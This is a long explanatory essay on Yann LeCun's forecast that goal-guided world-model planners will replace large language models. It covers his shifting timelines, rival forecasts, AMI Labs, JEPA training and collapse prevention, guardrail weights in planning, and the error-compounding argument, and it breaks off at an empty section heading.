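# Will large language models be replaced by AI systems that plan toward specified goals?

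## What exactly is being forecast, and who says so?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, forecasts that systems that search for actions to achieve a given goal will replace LLMs at the centre of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, expect the models they already build to rival human intelligence soon. The disagreement is hard to define precisely because LeCun has made several different claims over the years, with different dates.

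### How a language model works

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. A model might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", for example. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. LeCun gave the standard explanation at Davos in January 2025, in a session that the World Economic Forum transcribed. He said that nobody can predict which word will follow a given text, but a model can produce a probability for each word in the dictionary because language consists of discrete items that can be listed.

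LLMs are trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. For the sentence "The capital of Norway is Oslo", the training program shows the network the first five words, reads the probability p that the network gives to "Oslo", and computes a loss of −ln p. If p is 0.2 the loss is 1.61; if p is 0.8 the loss is 0.22. The program then changes the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process on other text an enormous number of times. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, puts typical LLMs at 1 billion to 500 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion training tokens. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, gives a typical figure of 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day.

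To write, the trained network runs in a loop. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a small program picks one and appends it to the text, and the network computes again with the longer text as its input. This is autoregressive generation: each step takes the output of the earlier steps as given. For a prompt c, the probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ is a product with one factor per token:

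P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The basic loop has no step that compares complete answers and keeps the best one, and much of LeCun's complaint about LLMs is about this.

After next-token training, companies train the model further on example conversations and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct results more probable. The model still writes one token at a time, but it now favours tokens that tend to lead to a correct result, whether or not a human author would have written them. People who expect LLMs to keep improving base that expectation largely on this further training.

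"Architecture" can mean the structure of a neural network or the arrangement of a whole system: its parts, what passes between them, and which computation produces the output. LeCun's forecast is about architecture in the second sense. Nearly all LLMs use the same network structure, the transformer, which builds its representation of each token by drawing on the tokens before it. LeCun's collaborators also build their systems from transformers, so transformers could well remain in use after LLMs are replaced. In the Brown slides, LeCun describes an LLM agent as mapping a situation directly to an action. His alternative tests candidate actions before taking any of them, using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state from its present state and an action.

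### The forecast and its dates

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the architecture he now calls objective-driven. In the Harvard slides of March 2024, he wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", arguing that nobody can control them or make them factual or non-toxic, and that a small chance of error at each token multiplies over a long answer. He thought the problem could not be fixed "without a major redesign", which leaves some room for argument about whether the redesigned system would still count as an LLM. He did not yet give a date for the change.

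LeCun dated the forecast in three different ways during one session at Davos in January 2025. He first said that a new paradigm of AI architectures would emerge within three to five years. Then, answering an audience question, he put the shelf life of LLMs at "probably three to five years" and said that within five "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The transcript is garbled at the next words, which AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) rendered as "at least not as the central component of an AI system". Later, asked about models that only pretend to share their trainers' values, he dropped that qualification and said that LLMs were "not going to be with us five years from now" and that objective-driven systems would replace them.

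These are different predictions, since a new kind of system can emerge without displacing anything, and LLMs can remain in use after they stop being the central component. The "central component" version is the one worth testing because it is the most carefully worded, and the flat statement that LLMs will be gone seems to be shorthand for it. LeCun's timeline was also conditional. The new systems would arrive in three to five years if the plan his group at Meta was working on succeeded as quickly as the group hoped. He left Meta ten months later.

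LeCun's other statements fit the Davos timetable poorly. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that he had previously said world models might take about a decade to mature. He was more cautious still at Brown in April 2026. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he told the audience that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. He added that the job was almost certainly harder than people think, as it had been for the past 70 years. Second-hand accounts of a Bloomberg interview in June 2026 have him saying that LLMs will be largely obsolete within five years. This is vaguer than what he said at Davos, and it deserves less weight than a statement with a transcript.

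Counting from the day of each statement gives these deadlines:

| Occasion | What LeCun said would happen | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, March 2024 | LLMs are "doomed" | No date | LeCun |
| Davos, January 2025 | LLMs stop being the central component of AI systems | January 2028 to January 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| Some time before November 2025 | World models mature | Around the mid-2030s | Fortune |
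| Brown, April 2026 | At best, confidence in a path to human-level AI | April 2031 | Brown University |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | LLMs are largely obsolete | Mid-2031 | Second-hand accounts |

If accounts of the Bloomberg interview are right, LeCun's outer deadline was still five years away in June 2026, 17 months after he put it five years away at Davos. One postponement proves little, but it is a reason to judge his forecast against the Davos dates as well as the later ones.

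The claim changed along with the date. In 2024 LeCun said LLMs were not good for mathematics, reasoning or using tools such as calculators and search engines. Two years later he opened the Brown slides by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that by June 2026, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he was calling LLMs useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisting that no path to human-level intelligence goes through them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a session a year earlier in which he had already explained his phrase "dead end" in much the same way, saying that LLMs are useful tools but insufficient for human-level AI.

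So the prediction has largely shifted from what people will use to what LLMs can never become. The newer prediction is much easier to defend, because it could still be true if LLMs were doing most of the world's office work in 2035, whereas the Davos statement would plainly be false.

In one respect, though, LeCun's position hardened. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", which left open whether scaling combined with other methods might work. In December 2025, in The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (2025), he said that scaling was "never going to work" even with synthetic data, thousands of people hired to teach the model, and new variations on reinforcement learning. The leading laboratories follow this combined approach, so his later claim contradicts their forecast, while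 his earlier one did not.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The forecast consists of three claims: LLMs will reach a limit that neither more scale nor further training can overcome, a goal-guided system will replace them, and this will happen by about 2030 or 2031. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

The first claim is that LLMs have a limit. LeCun said at Davos that they lack four abilities that intelligent behaviour requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and complex planning. A permanent failure at any one of these would limit LLMs in some way. But his later concession about mathematics makes it harder to keep reasoning on the list, and by 2026 he was mostly emphasizing the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris that July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called LLMs "completely useless,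 essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. A limit in understanding the physical world would matter a great deal for robots but less for software.

Even if LLMs stop improving, their successor may not be the one LeCun has in mind, which is a system that takes a goal as an input. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying of such systems that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Something else could take over instead, such as a model that goes on learning after its release. Companies that build world models also disagree on the design. World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, uses generative models to turn a prompt into a three-dimensional scene, but in the Brown slides LeCun lists generative models and world simulators among the things that world models should not be.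 If World Labs succeeded, that would therefore support "world models" in general but count against his version of them. Goal-guided systems might also succeed without replacing LLMs, for instance by taking over factories and warehouses while LLMs keep improving at everything they do now.

So evidence for one claim does not support the next. A demonstration that LLMs cannot load a dishwasher is not evidence about whether a planning system can. In his lectures, LeCun tends not to separate the two. He lists many things LLMs do badly, then shows a diagram of the alternative.

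The date is the weakest of the three parts of the forecast, since LeCun's own statements spread it over most of a decade. It also limits how probable the whole forecast can be. Someone who gives a successor a one-in-five chance of taking over by 2031 cannot give the complete forecast more than one in five, however convincing they find the argument about limits.

### Who expects language models to suffice

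The rival forecast is that LLMs will remain the main approach to AI, and that scale and further training will bring them to human-level ability or beyond. Its best-known proponents run the companies that build LLMs. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Davos audience in January 2026 that AI would do everything software developers now do within a year, and would be capable of "Nobel-level" research in several scientific fields within two. He also predicted that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that AI is already beginning to move past human-level general intelligence towards "superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than all humans combined.

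Neither statement, as Kahn reports it, mentions architecture. Both men are predicting what AI models will do, and readers have to infer that they mean LLMs from the fact that their companies build them. The inference is reasonable, but Anthropic could meet Amodei's deadline with a system that LeCun would no longer call an LLM, and Amodei and LeCun would then both claim to have been right.

The timing is more useful. Amodei's predictions fall due in January 2027, January 2028 and January 2031, so the two most striking can be judged by the time LeCun's window opens. If LLMs are doing Nobel-level research in several fields by January 2028, it will be very hard to maintain that they cannot reason. If they aren't, we could conclude only that Amodei expected it too soon. LeCun has directly disputed the short-term forecast, saying at VivaTech that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data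 center" (Amodei's phrase) in 2027.

Everyone quoted here has something to sell. Amodei and Altman sell LLMs, and since early 2026 LeCun has had a company, AMI Labs, that sells, or means to sell, the alternative. But he made his Davos forecast before the company existed, so it was not a pitch to its investors, whatever else was behind it. At the time he worked for a firm that was spending heavily on LLMs, and Kahn writes that, by LeCun's own account, his views made him unpopular there.

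Several researchers accept a limit of some sort without accepting LeCun's successor or his dates:

- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and gives even odds of human-level AI within the decade, told a Davos audience that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, long-term memory and planning.
- Yejin Choi, whom Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* describes as a critic of scaling laws, works on models that continue to learn after their main training or while they are answering.
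- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also regards LLMs as a dead end, on the ground that they have no real goal, but he looks to agents that learn from their own experience.

Hassabis is the important case because his company builds Gemini and he, like LeCun, lists memory, reasoning and planning as gaps. But a breakthrough in long-term memory could be added to an LLM as easily as it could replace one, and in his remarks Hassabis doesn't commit to the view that LLMs will be replaced.

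### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, and his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), launched in January 2026 with its headquarters in Paris. He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alex LeBrun, a former Meta colleague who co-founded the health-technology company Nabla. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March, announced a seed round of $1.03 billion and described the company's aim as building controllable and safe AI systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan". Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money, which implies about $4.5 billion after it. Becher's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (2026) quotes LeBrun as saying it would take "about one year" to get the first things usable in a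 product. The company still had no product on the market in September 2026. That month Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. In the Brown slides, LeCun says the long-run ambition is to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". At RAISE he described more modest applications in industrial process control, power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing. He says LLMs are useless for the sensor data in such places, so AMI Labs could do good business there for years without replacing any LLMs.

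## How would a system guided by an explicit goal choose what to do?

AMI Labs is developing a design that LeCun (2022) proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, before the company existed. The system has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that adjusts the other five to the task. LeCun wrote that others had already formulated almost all of the ideas in it. Since the 1950s, for example, control engineers have used models to predict the effects of actions. The main change is that LeCun's system would learn its world model and part of its cost function from data.

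### One round of planning

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a factory yard. In the objective-driven architecture it would go through these steps:

1. **Perceive.** An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers. This list is the latent state, the system's internal summary of the present situation.
2. **Propose.** The actor suggests a sequence of actions, such as steering and speed commands for the next ten seconds.
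3. **Predict.** The world model computes the latent state that should follow the first action, then the state that should follow the second, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. **Score.** Cost functions turn the predicted states into a single number, with lower numbers meaning better outcomes. The task cost measures how far the robot ends up from its goal. Guardrail costs add a penalty for states that break a safety rule, such as coming too close to a person.
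5. **Search.** An optimiser changes the proposed actions to lower the total cost, repeating the prediction and scoring each time.
6. **Act.** The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, throws the rest of the plan away, looks at the yard again and starts over.

Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. The robot discards most of each plan because the later steps depend on predictions about the yard, which may have changed by the time the robot reaches those steps.

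For a plan of n actions, the problem is to choose a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ so as to minimise

C_task(sₙ) + w × [C_guard(s₁) + … + C_guard(sₙ)]

where s₀ = Enc(x) and sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here x is the sensor reading, Enc the encoder, Pred the world model, and w the weight on the guardrail cost. In the Harvard slides, LeCun applies the guardrail costs to every predicted state and the task cost to the last one. A collision along the way therefore adds to a plan's total cost even if the plan reaches the goal.

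The user's goal enters through the task cost, C_task. In working planners, the goal is usually an image. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper that LeCun co-supervised, gives the system an image of the desired outcome and encodes it with the same network that encodes the current view. The task cost is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoded goal. This is convenient for moving a cube to a marked spot, but it is much less clear what image would represent "find a cheaper supplier". The architecture allows any cost function, but somebody has to write it or train it.

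### The weight on a guardrail

The yard has two routes. The short one crosses a lane that forklifts use, and it has a task cost of 1 and a predicted collision risk of 0.2. The long one goes around the building, with a task cost of 3 and no predicted risk. If the guardrail cost is simply the predicted risk, the totals are:

- short route: 1 + 0.2w
- long route: 3 + 0w = 3

At w = 5 the short route has the lower total, 2, so the planner takes it. At w = 20 its total rises to 5, and the planner goes around. The two routes' totals are equal at w = 10, so the planner switches to the long route once w exceeds 10.

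The weight is an exchange rate between delay and danger, and someone has to pick it. It also works only through the predicted risk. If the world model puts the risk at 0.02 when it is really 0.2, the switch happens at w = 100 instead, and a designer who chose 20 to be on the safe side will see the robot drive through the forklift lane. (Whether guardrails of this kind would make AI safer overall is a separate question, for a later section.)

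LeCun's design is ambiguous about how fixed its guardrails are. The Harvard slides describe them as "immutable objective terms". The corresponding part in the 2022 paper is a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which LeCun says must not be open to learning or outside modification, because the system might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. A trainable "critic" estimates future intrinsic costs. But the total cost is a weighted sum of both kinds of term, and the configurator sets the weights so that the system can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. In the yard example, a configurator that lowered w from 20 to 5 would send the robot down the short route without changing the collision term itself. A guardrail's weight would therefore also have to be fixed for the guardrail to be immutable in any useful sense.

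This question is still mostly about a proposal. The planning equations that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 contain only distances to goals and subgoals, with no guardrail term.

### How the optimiser searches

LeCun's preferred search method is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Training adjusts the network's parameters, whereas planning holds them fixed and adjusts the actions. Planning this way is possible because every module is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in any action would change the final cost.

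For example, a robot at position 0 on a line might have two moves to get as close as it can to a goal at position 10, with positions measured in metres. The world model adds each move to the current position, and the task cost is the squared distance between the final position and the goal. Before the robot moves, an optimiser starts with a plan of two 2-metre moves, which gives a predicted final position of 4 and a cost of 36. The derivative of the cost with respect to each move is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, so longer moves would lower the cost. With a step size of 0.1, the optimiser lengthens each move by 1.2 metres, which changes the predicted position to 6.4 and reduces the cost to about 13. A second round of the same calculation reduces the cost to about 4.7.

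Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts. In the yard, every plan between the two routes runs into the building and so has a very high cost. An optimiser that starts with a short-route plan will therefore refine that plan and never reach the long route, even at w = 20. One remedy is to start from many different plans and keep the best result. Zhang and colleagues do this by running gradient descent on multiple candidate trajectories.

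The cross-entropy method needs no gradients. It draws many action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each with the world model, keeps the best few, fits a new distribution to those, and draws again from it. Suppose the robot on the line has just one move. A real planner would draw hundreds of lengths, but say this one draws only 1, 4, 7 and 12 metres. Their scores are 81, 36, 9 and 4, where lower is better. Keeping the best two moves the average from 6 to 9.5 and shrinks the spread, so the next draws fall closer to 10.

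This method can handle costs that change abruptly, such as the cost of a collision that either happens or doesn't. A wide first draw will probably include both routes around the building, but if the best few sequences include some from each side, their average leads toward the wall. The method also needs a lot of computation. Testing 300 candidates of ten steps each, over five rounds, takes 15,000 runs of the world model before the robot does anything. LeCun accepts several other methods, including dynamic programming and tree search, which suit problems with a limited set of possible actions.

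Because planning takes so much computation, the 2022 design also has a fast mode. The system plans for a while, then trains a separate network, called a policy, to produce the actions that planning would have found. LeCun describes the result as a new skill "compiled" into a network. In the fast mode, the system goes straight from situation to action, as LeCun says LLM agents do. It doesn't use the world model or the cost module, so nothing checks the action against the guardrails before the robot takes it. The policy's actions will be as safe as the plans it learned from, at least in situations similar to those it was trained on.

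### Why predict latent states?

LeCun thinks a world model shouldn't try to predict the next camera image directly, because the world is only partly predictable. An LLM can handle uncertainty by assigning a probability to each token in a list, but there is no comparable list of all possible images.

A network trained to produce a single image with the smallest squared error learns to produce the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a car approaching a fork is equally likely to end up one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1). A network that always answers +1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A network that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1, so training favours it, even though the car will never be there. In video, this averaging produces a blur. Image and video generators avoid it by adding a random input, so that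 each run produces one sharp possibility. LeCun still objects that they must predict every detail. His examples are the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond, which a robot usually doesn't need to predict.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Training uses pairs of observations, such as the view before an action and the view after it. One encoder turns the earlier view into a latent state and another, often the same network, does this for the later view. A predictor then takes the earlier latent state and the action, and tries to produce the later latent state. The prediction loss is

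‖Pred(Enc(before), action) − Enc(after)‖²

The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor together, so the encoder can lower the loss by leaving the leaves and ripples out of the latent state.

There is some direct evidence that this happens. Zhang and colleagues trained a stack of JEPAs, each looking further ahead than the one below, on a simulated four-room building. An agent moved around the building, as did a distracting dot that drifted smoothly but sometimes jumped to a random place. They then froze the encoders and trained small networks to read the two positions from the latent states. At higher levels the dot's position became harder to recover, while the agent's stayed accurate. In the datasets where a simulated robot pushed or lifted objects, however, little information disappeared at higher levels, apparently because nothing there changed much faster than anything else.

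But an encoder trained this way drops what is hard to predict, even though it can be important. For example, a child standing at the kerb is hard to predict but matters a great deal to a self-driving car. LeCun saw a version of this problem in 2022 and suggested training the system to predict additional quantities that people already know to be relevant. That would probably help, but it would bring back some of the hand-picking that learning from raw observation was supposed to remove.

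When several futures are possible and the difference matters, a JEPA can have an extra input that represents what its other inputs can't predict. At the fork, an input of 0 might mean left and 1 might mean right, and the planner can test its actions against both. But two possibilities at each of 20 steps make more than a million trajectories, so the planner has to sample or prune them.

### Why JEPAs collapse, and what prevents it

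The prediction loss above has a useless solution. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers for every image, the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting that list. Researchers call this collapse. A planner with a collapsed world model would predict the same outcome for every action, so it would score the forklift lane and the long route equally. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all inputs get nearly identical latent states, from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states vary but use only a few of their dimensions.

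A model that has to reconstruct the image can't collapse to a constant representation, because it couldn't recover the image from one. LeCun's decision not to predict pixels makes collapse possible, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into avoiding it.

Meta's I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, train a student to predict latent states supplied by a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the student's encoder. The training program never adjusts the teacher directly to make prediction easier. This works well in practice, but LeCun said in 2024 that its disadvantage is that "we don't completely understand why it works". VICReg, an earlier method from his group, is easier to interpret. It penalises the encoder when any component of the latent state varies too little across a batch of examples, or when different components vary together.

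SIGReg, the method introduced with LeJEPA, sets a stricter target. It pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg checks it one line at a time:

1. It takes the latent states for a batch of examples and picks random directions in latent space (256 by default in the published code).
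2. It projects every latent state onto each direction, which gives a list of ordinary numbers per direction.
3. It measures how far each list departs from a standard bell curve, using a statistic called the Epps–Pulley test.
4. It averages the departures and adds the result to the training loss.

A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut. It implies that if a distribution's projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve, the distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. No program can test every direction, so SIGReg tests some of them and picks new ones at every training step. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

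It is easy to see why a constant encoder fails the test. For a list of numbers z, the test computes the average of e^(itz) at several values of t. A standard bell curve gives e^(−t²/2), which is about 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. If every z is the same, the average has magnitude 1 at every t, whatever the constant is. The penalty is therefore large, and the encoder can reduce it only by spreading the latent states out. The complete loss is

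(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

where λ sets the balance. Balestriero and LeCun tried it on more than 60 network architectures without needing a teacher network.

They also argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the best possible target. If the cloud is stretched in some directions, a simple readout of the latent state will do worse on at least one later task than it would with a round cloud. This is a worst-case argument for someone who knows nothing about the later tasks. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) objects that using a round cloud assumes all directions are interchangeable, and a robot's designers normally know something about the tasks it will have to do.

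A sharper criticism, from Das and Chaudhari's *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (November 2026), is that SIGReg's test can pass latent states that use only some of their dimensions. They built batches of 256 latent states with 64 dimensions each, confined them to fewer dimensions, and optimised them to pass the test. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Adding more random directions did not help the test detect the unused dimensions, but larger batches did. Das and Chaudhari designed these batches to fool the test, but they also found that features from ordinary LeJEPA training use far fewer dimensions than they nominally have.

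SIGReg does prevent collapse to a constant, and it reduces partial collapse even if it doesn't eliminate it. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), adding SIGReg to I-JEPA raised the effective rank of the latent states, roughly the number of dimensions in use, from 107 to 186. The method may not last in its present form, since Das and Chaudhari's own replacement matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on a standard image benchmark with less than a quarter of the training. Partial collapse matters to a planner because the missing dimensions might have held information it needs. If the world model no longer represents forklifts, for example, it will give the short route a low risk at any setting of w.

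### Energies instead of probabilities

LeCun describes both prediction and planning in terms of energy-based models, which take two inputs, x and y, and compute a number called the energy, F(x, y), that is low when x and y fit together and high when they don't. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives the example that slow driving should have low energy when there is snow on the road. To use the model, one fixes x and searches for the y with the lowest energy. In a JEPA, the energy is the prediction error, and collapse means that the energy is equally low for every pair of x and y, so everything appears to fit.

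LeCun also uses "energy" for the cost that a planner minimises. This can be confusing, because prediction error concerns whether an outcome is plausible, while cost concerns whether it is desirable. A collision in the forklift lane could be plausible and still have a very high cost.

A probability model has an additional obligation, because its numbers must add up to 1. Energies can be converted into probabilities with the formula

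P(y | x) = e^(−βF(x, y)) / Z

where β is a positive constant and Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−βF(x, y′)) over every possible y′. With two routes this is easy. At w = 20 the costs are 5 and 3, and with β = 1 the formula gives the short route 12% and the long route 88%. For all possible videos, Z is an integral that nobody can compute. A planner doesn't need it, since Z is the same for every option and so makes no difference to which option has the lowest cost.

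LLMs keep the sum manageable by normalising one token at a time. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), a draft blog post, compares this with normalising over complete answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 20 tokens, an LLM adds up 100,000 terms at each of 20 steps, or 2 million in all. A model that scored complete answers and then converted the scores to probabilities would have to add up 100,000²⁰ terms, or 10¹⁰⁰. The drawback of the LLM's method is that it must fix each token before generating the rest of the answer.

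Energies also have drawbacks. Dawid and LeCun point out that they make uncertainty hard to express and that their units are arbitrary, so the energies of two separately trained models are not directly comparable. The arbitrary units seem to me a larger problem for the objective-driven architecture than their brief mention suggests, because adding a learned task cost to a learned guardrail cost combines two such energies. In the yard, w = 10 has a clear meaning only because the guardrail cost is a probability of collision. If it were an uncalibrated score, the designers would have to find a suitable w by trial and error.

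Probabilistic and energy-based models are also more alike than LeCun's advice to "abandon" probabilistic models implies. A probabilistic model is a special case of an energy-based one. If energy is defined as −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives an answer, then an LLM assigns an energy to every possible answer. Miranda notes that a transformer can compute either probabilities or energies. However, an ordinary LLM does not search for the complete answer with the lowest energy.

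### From New York to Paris

A system cannot plan every movement of a long task in advance. LeCun's standard example is a person in an office at New York University who wants to be in Paris. Planning a 12-hour journey as muscle movements, each lasting a hundredth of a second, would take 4.3 million steps. Most of those steps depend on things nobody could know in the office, such as where the taxi will stop.

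Hierarchical planning divides the problem among several levels, each with its own world model and guardrails. The top level works with coarse states and long steps. For a trip to Paris, its task cost is the distance to Paris, and its plan might be to get to an airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below. That level's task cost is the distance to the airport, and its plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Further levels break "go down to the street" into standing up and walking to the door, and so on down to muscle movements. In the Brown slides, LeCun also marks the uncertainties at each level. These are the airline and the airport at the upper level, and the traffic and whether to hail or call a taxi at the lower one.

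Each level passes the one below it a condition to satisfy. The top level might set the condition of being at the airport without specifying how to get there, so the lower level can use a train if there are no taxis. LeCun admitted in 2022 that there were few solutions to hierarchical planning and that most required people to define the intermediate steps in advance. He wanted the system to learn these steps as well.

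Zhang and colleagues have now built a working version. Its top level searches for coarse actions that minimise ‖ẑ − g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final state ẑ and the encoded goal g. The first state along the best predicted path becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level searches for finer actions whose predicted states, once translated into the upper level's latent space, are closest to the subgoal. The lowest level outputs real actions. The system carries out a few, observes the result, and plans again from the top. In simulated mazes, this worked better than planning at a single level.

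These experiments are still far from planning the journey to Paris. Each level takes steps twice as long as the level below, and the largest model has four levels, so one step at the top covers eight at the bottom. At that ratio, covering the journey's 4.3 million movements in a single top-level step would require more than 20 levels above the lowest one. Larger ratios would reduce the number of levels but make the search at each level harder.

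Planning strictly from the top down can also fail, because the upper level may choose a subgoal that the lower one cannot reach, such as an airport on the far side of a closed bridge. LeCun suggests optimising all the levels jointly. In the closed-loop system, repeated replanning gives some protection, provided the upper level can detect from its observations that the bridge is closed.

### How this differs from what an LLM does

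An LLM produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers. For a given length of preceding text, it does the same amount of computation whether the next token is the last digit of a hard sum or a full stop. LeCun regards this as a basic weakness. A planner can search longer when a problem is difficult and stop early when the first plan is good enough.

One run of a world model is a fixed computation, as is generating one token with an LLM. A planner can do more work by running its world model more times, and an LLM can do more by writing more tokens before it answers, as reasoning models do. The difference is that each of the planner's runs tests an action sequence against a stated objective, while the LLM's extra tokens have no such objective unless training or an outside program supplies one.

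Both designs also use each prediction as input for the next, a feature that LeCun criticises in LLMs. In his Brown slides, LeCun describes the world model as applied "auto-regressively in representation space". If a latent world model misplaces the robot by 2 centimetres in the same direction at each step, it will be a metre out after 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues give this compounding of errors as one reason for adding levels that take longer steps.

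Replanning limits how far errors build up, because the robot carries out only the first part of each plan before checking where it actually is. An LLM agent gets a similar correction when it runs a program and reads the error message. So step-by-step generation alone cannot explain why one design would fail and the other would not.

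## Do the errors of word-by-word generation pile up until long tasks fail?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a short calculation. In the Harvard slides, LeCun draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. He uses e for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the smaller tree. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

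P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1% per token, the chance of making no errors falls to 50% after about 69 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to 50% after about 693 tokens. Some problems take 100,000 tokens of reasoning. To have a 50% chance of getting through that many without an error, a model could average only one error in about 144,000 tokens.

LeCun was still presenting the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the argument's assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in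 a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

The formula's prediction also depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" and goes on to the right result. If only spotless text counts as correct, e is the rate of slips and every slip counts as a failure, but few users need the reasoning to be spotless. If any text that ends in the right result counts as correct, e covers only the mistakes from which the model never recovers. These could be much rarer than slips, in which case the formula would predict far fewer failures on long tasks.

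### Some tokens matter more than others

An LLM will rarely get the "of" in "the capital of Norway" wrong, whereas naming the capital takes knowledge. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. Key tokens have an error rate of e_key, and other tokens have a much lower error rate of e_non. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context.

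How much this helps depends on how fast k grows as the answer gets longer. With e_key at 1% and e_non at zero, the chance of a correct answer would be:

| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Square root of the length | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

If the share stays at 9%, the decay is still exponential, and the halfway point only moves from 69 tokens to about 766. Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than the text, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. But the 9% figure is a share of the text, so it doesn't by itself support slower growth, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their account gives a good reason to reject a uniform error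 rate, but it doesn't show that long answers are safe from accumulated errors.

### What happens when only the length changes?

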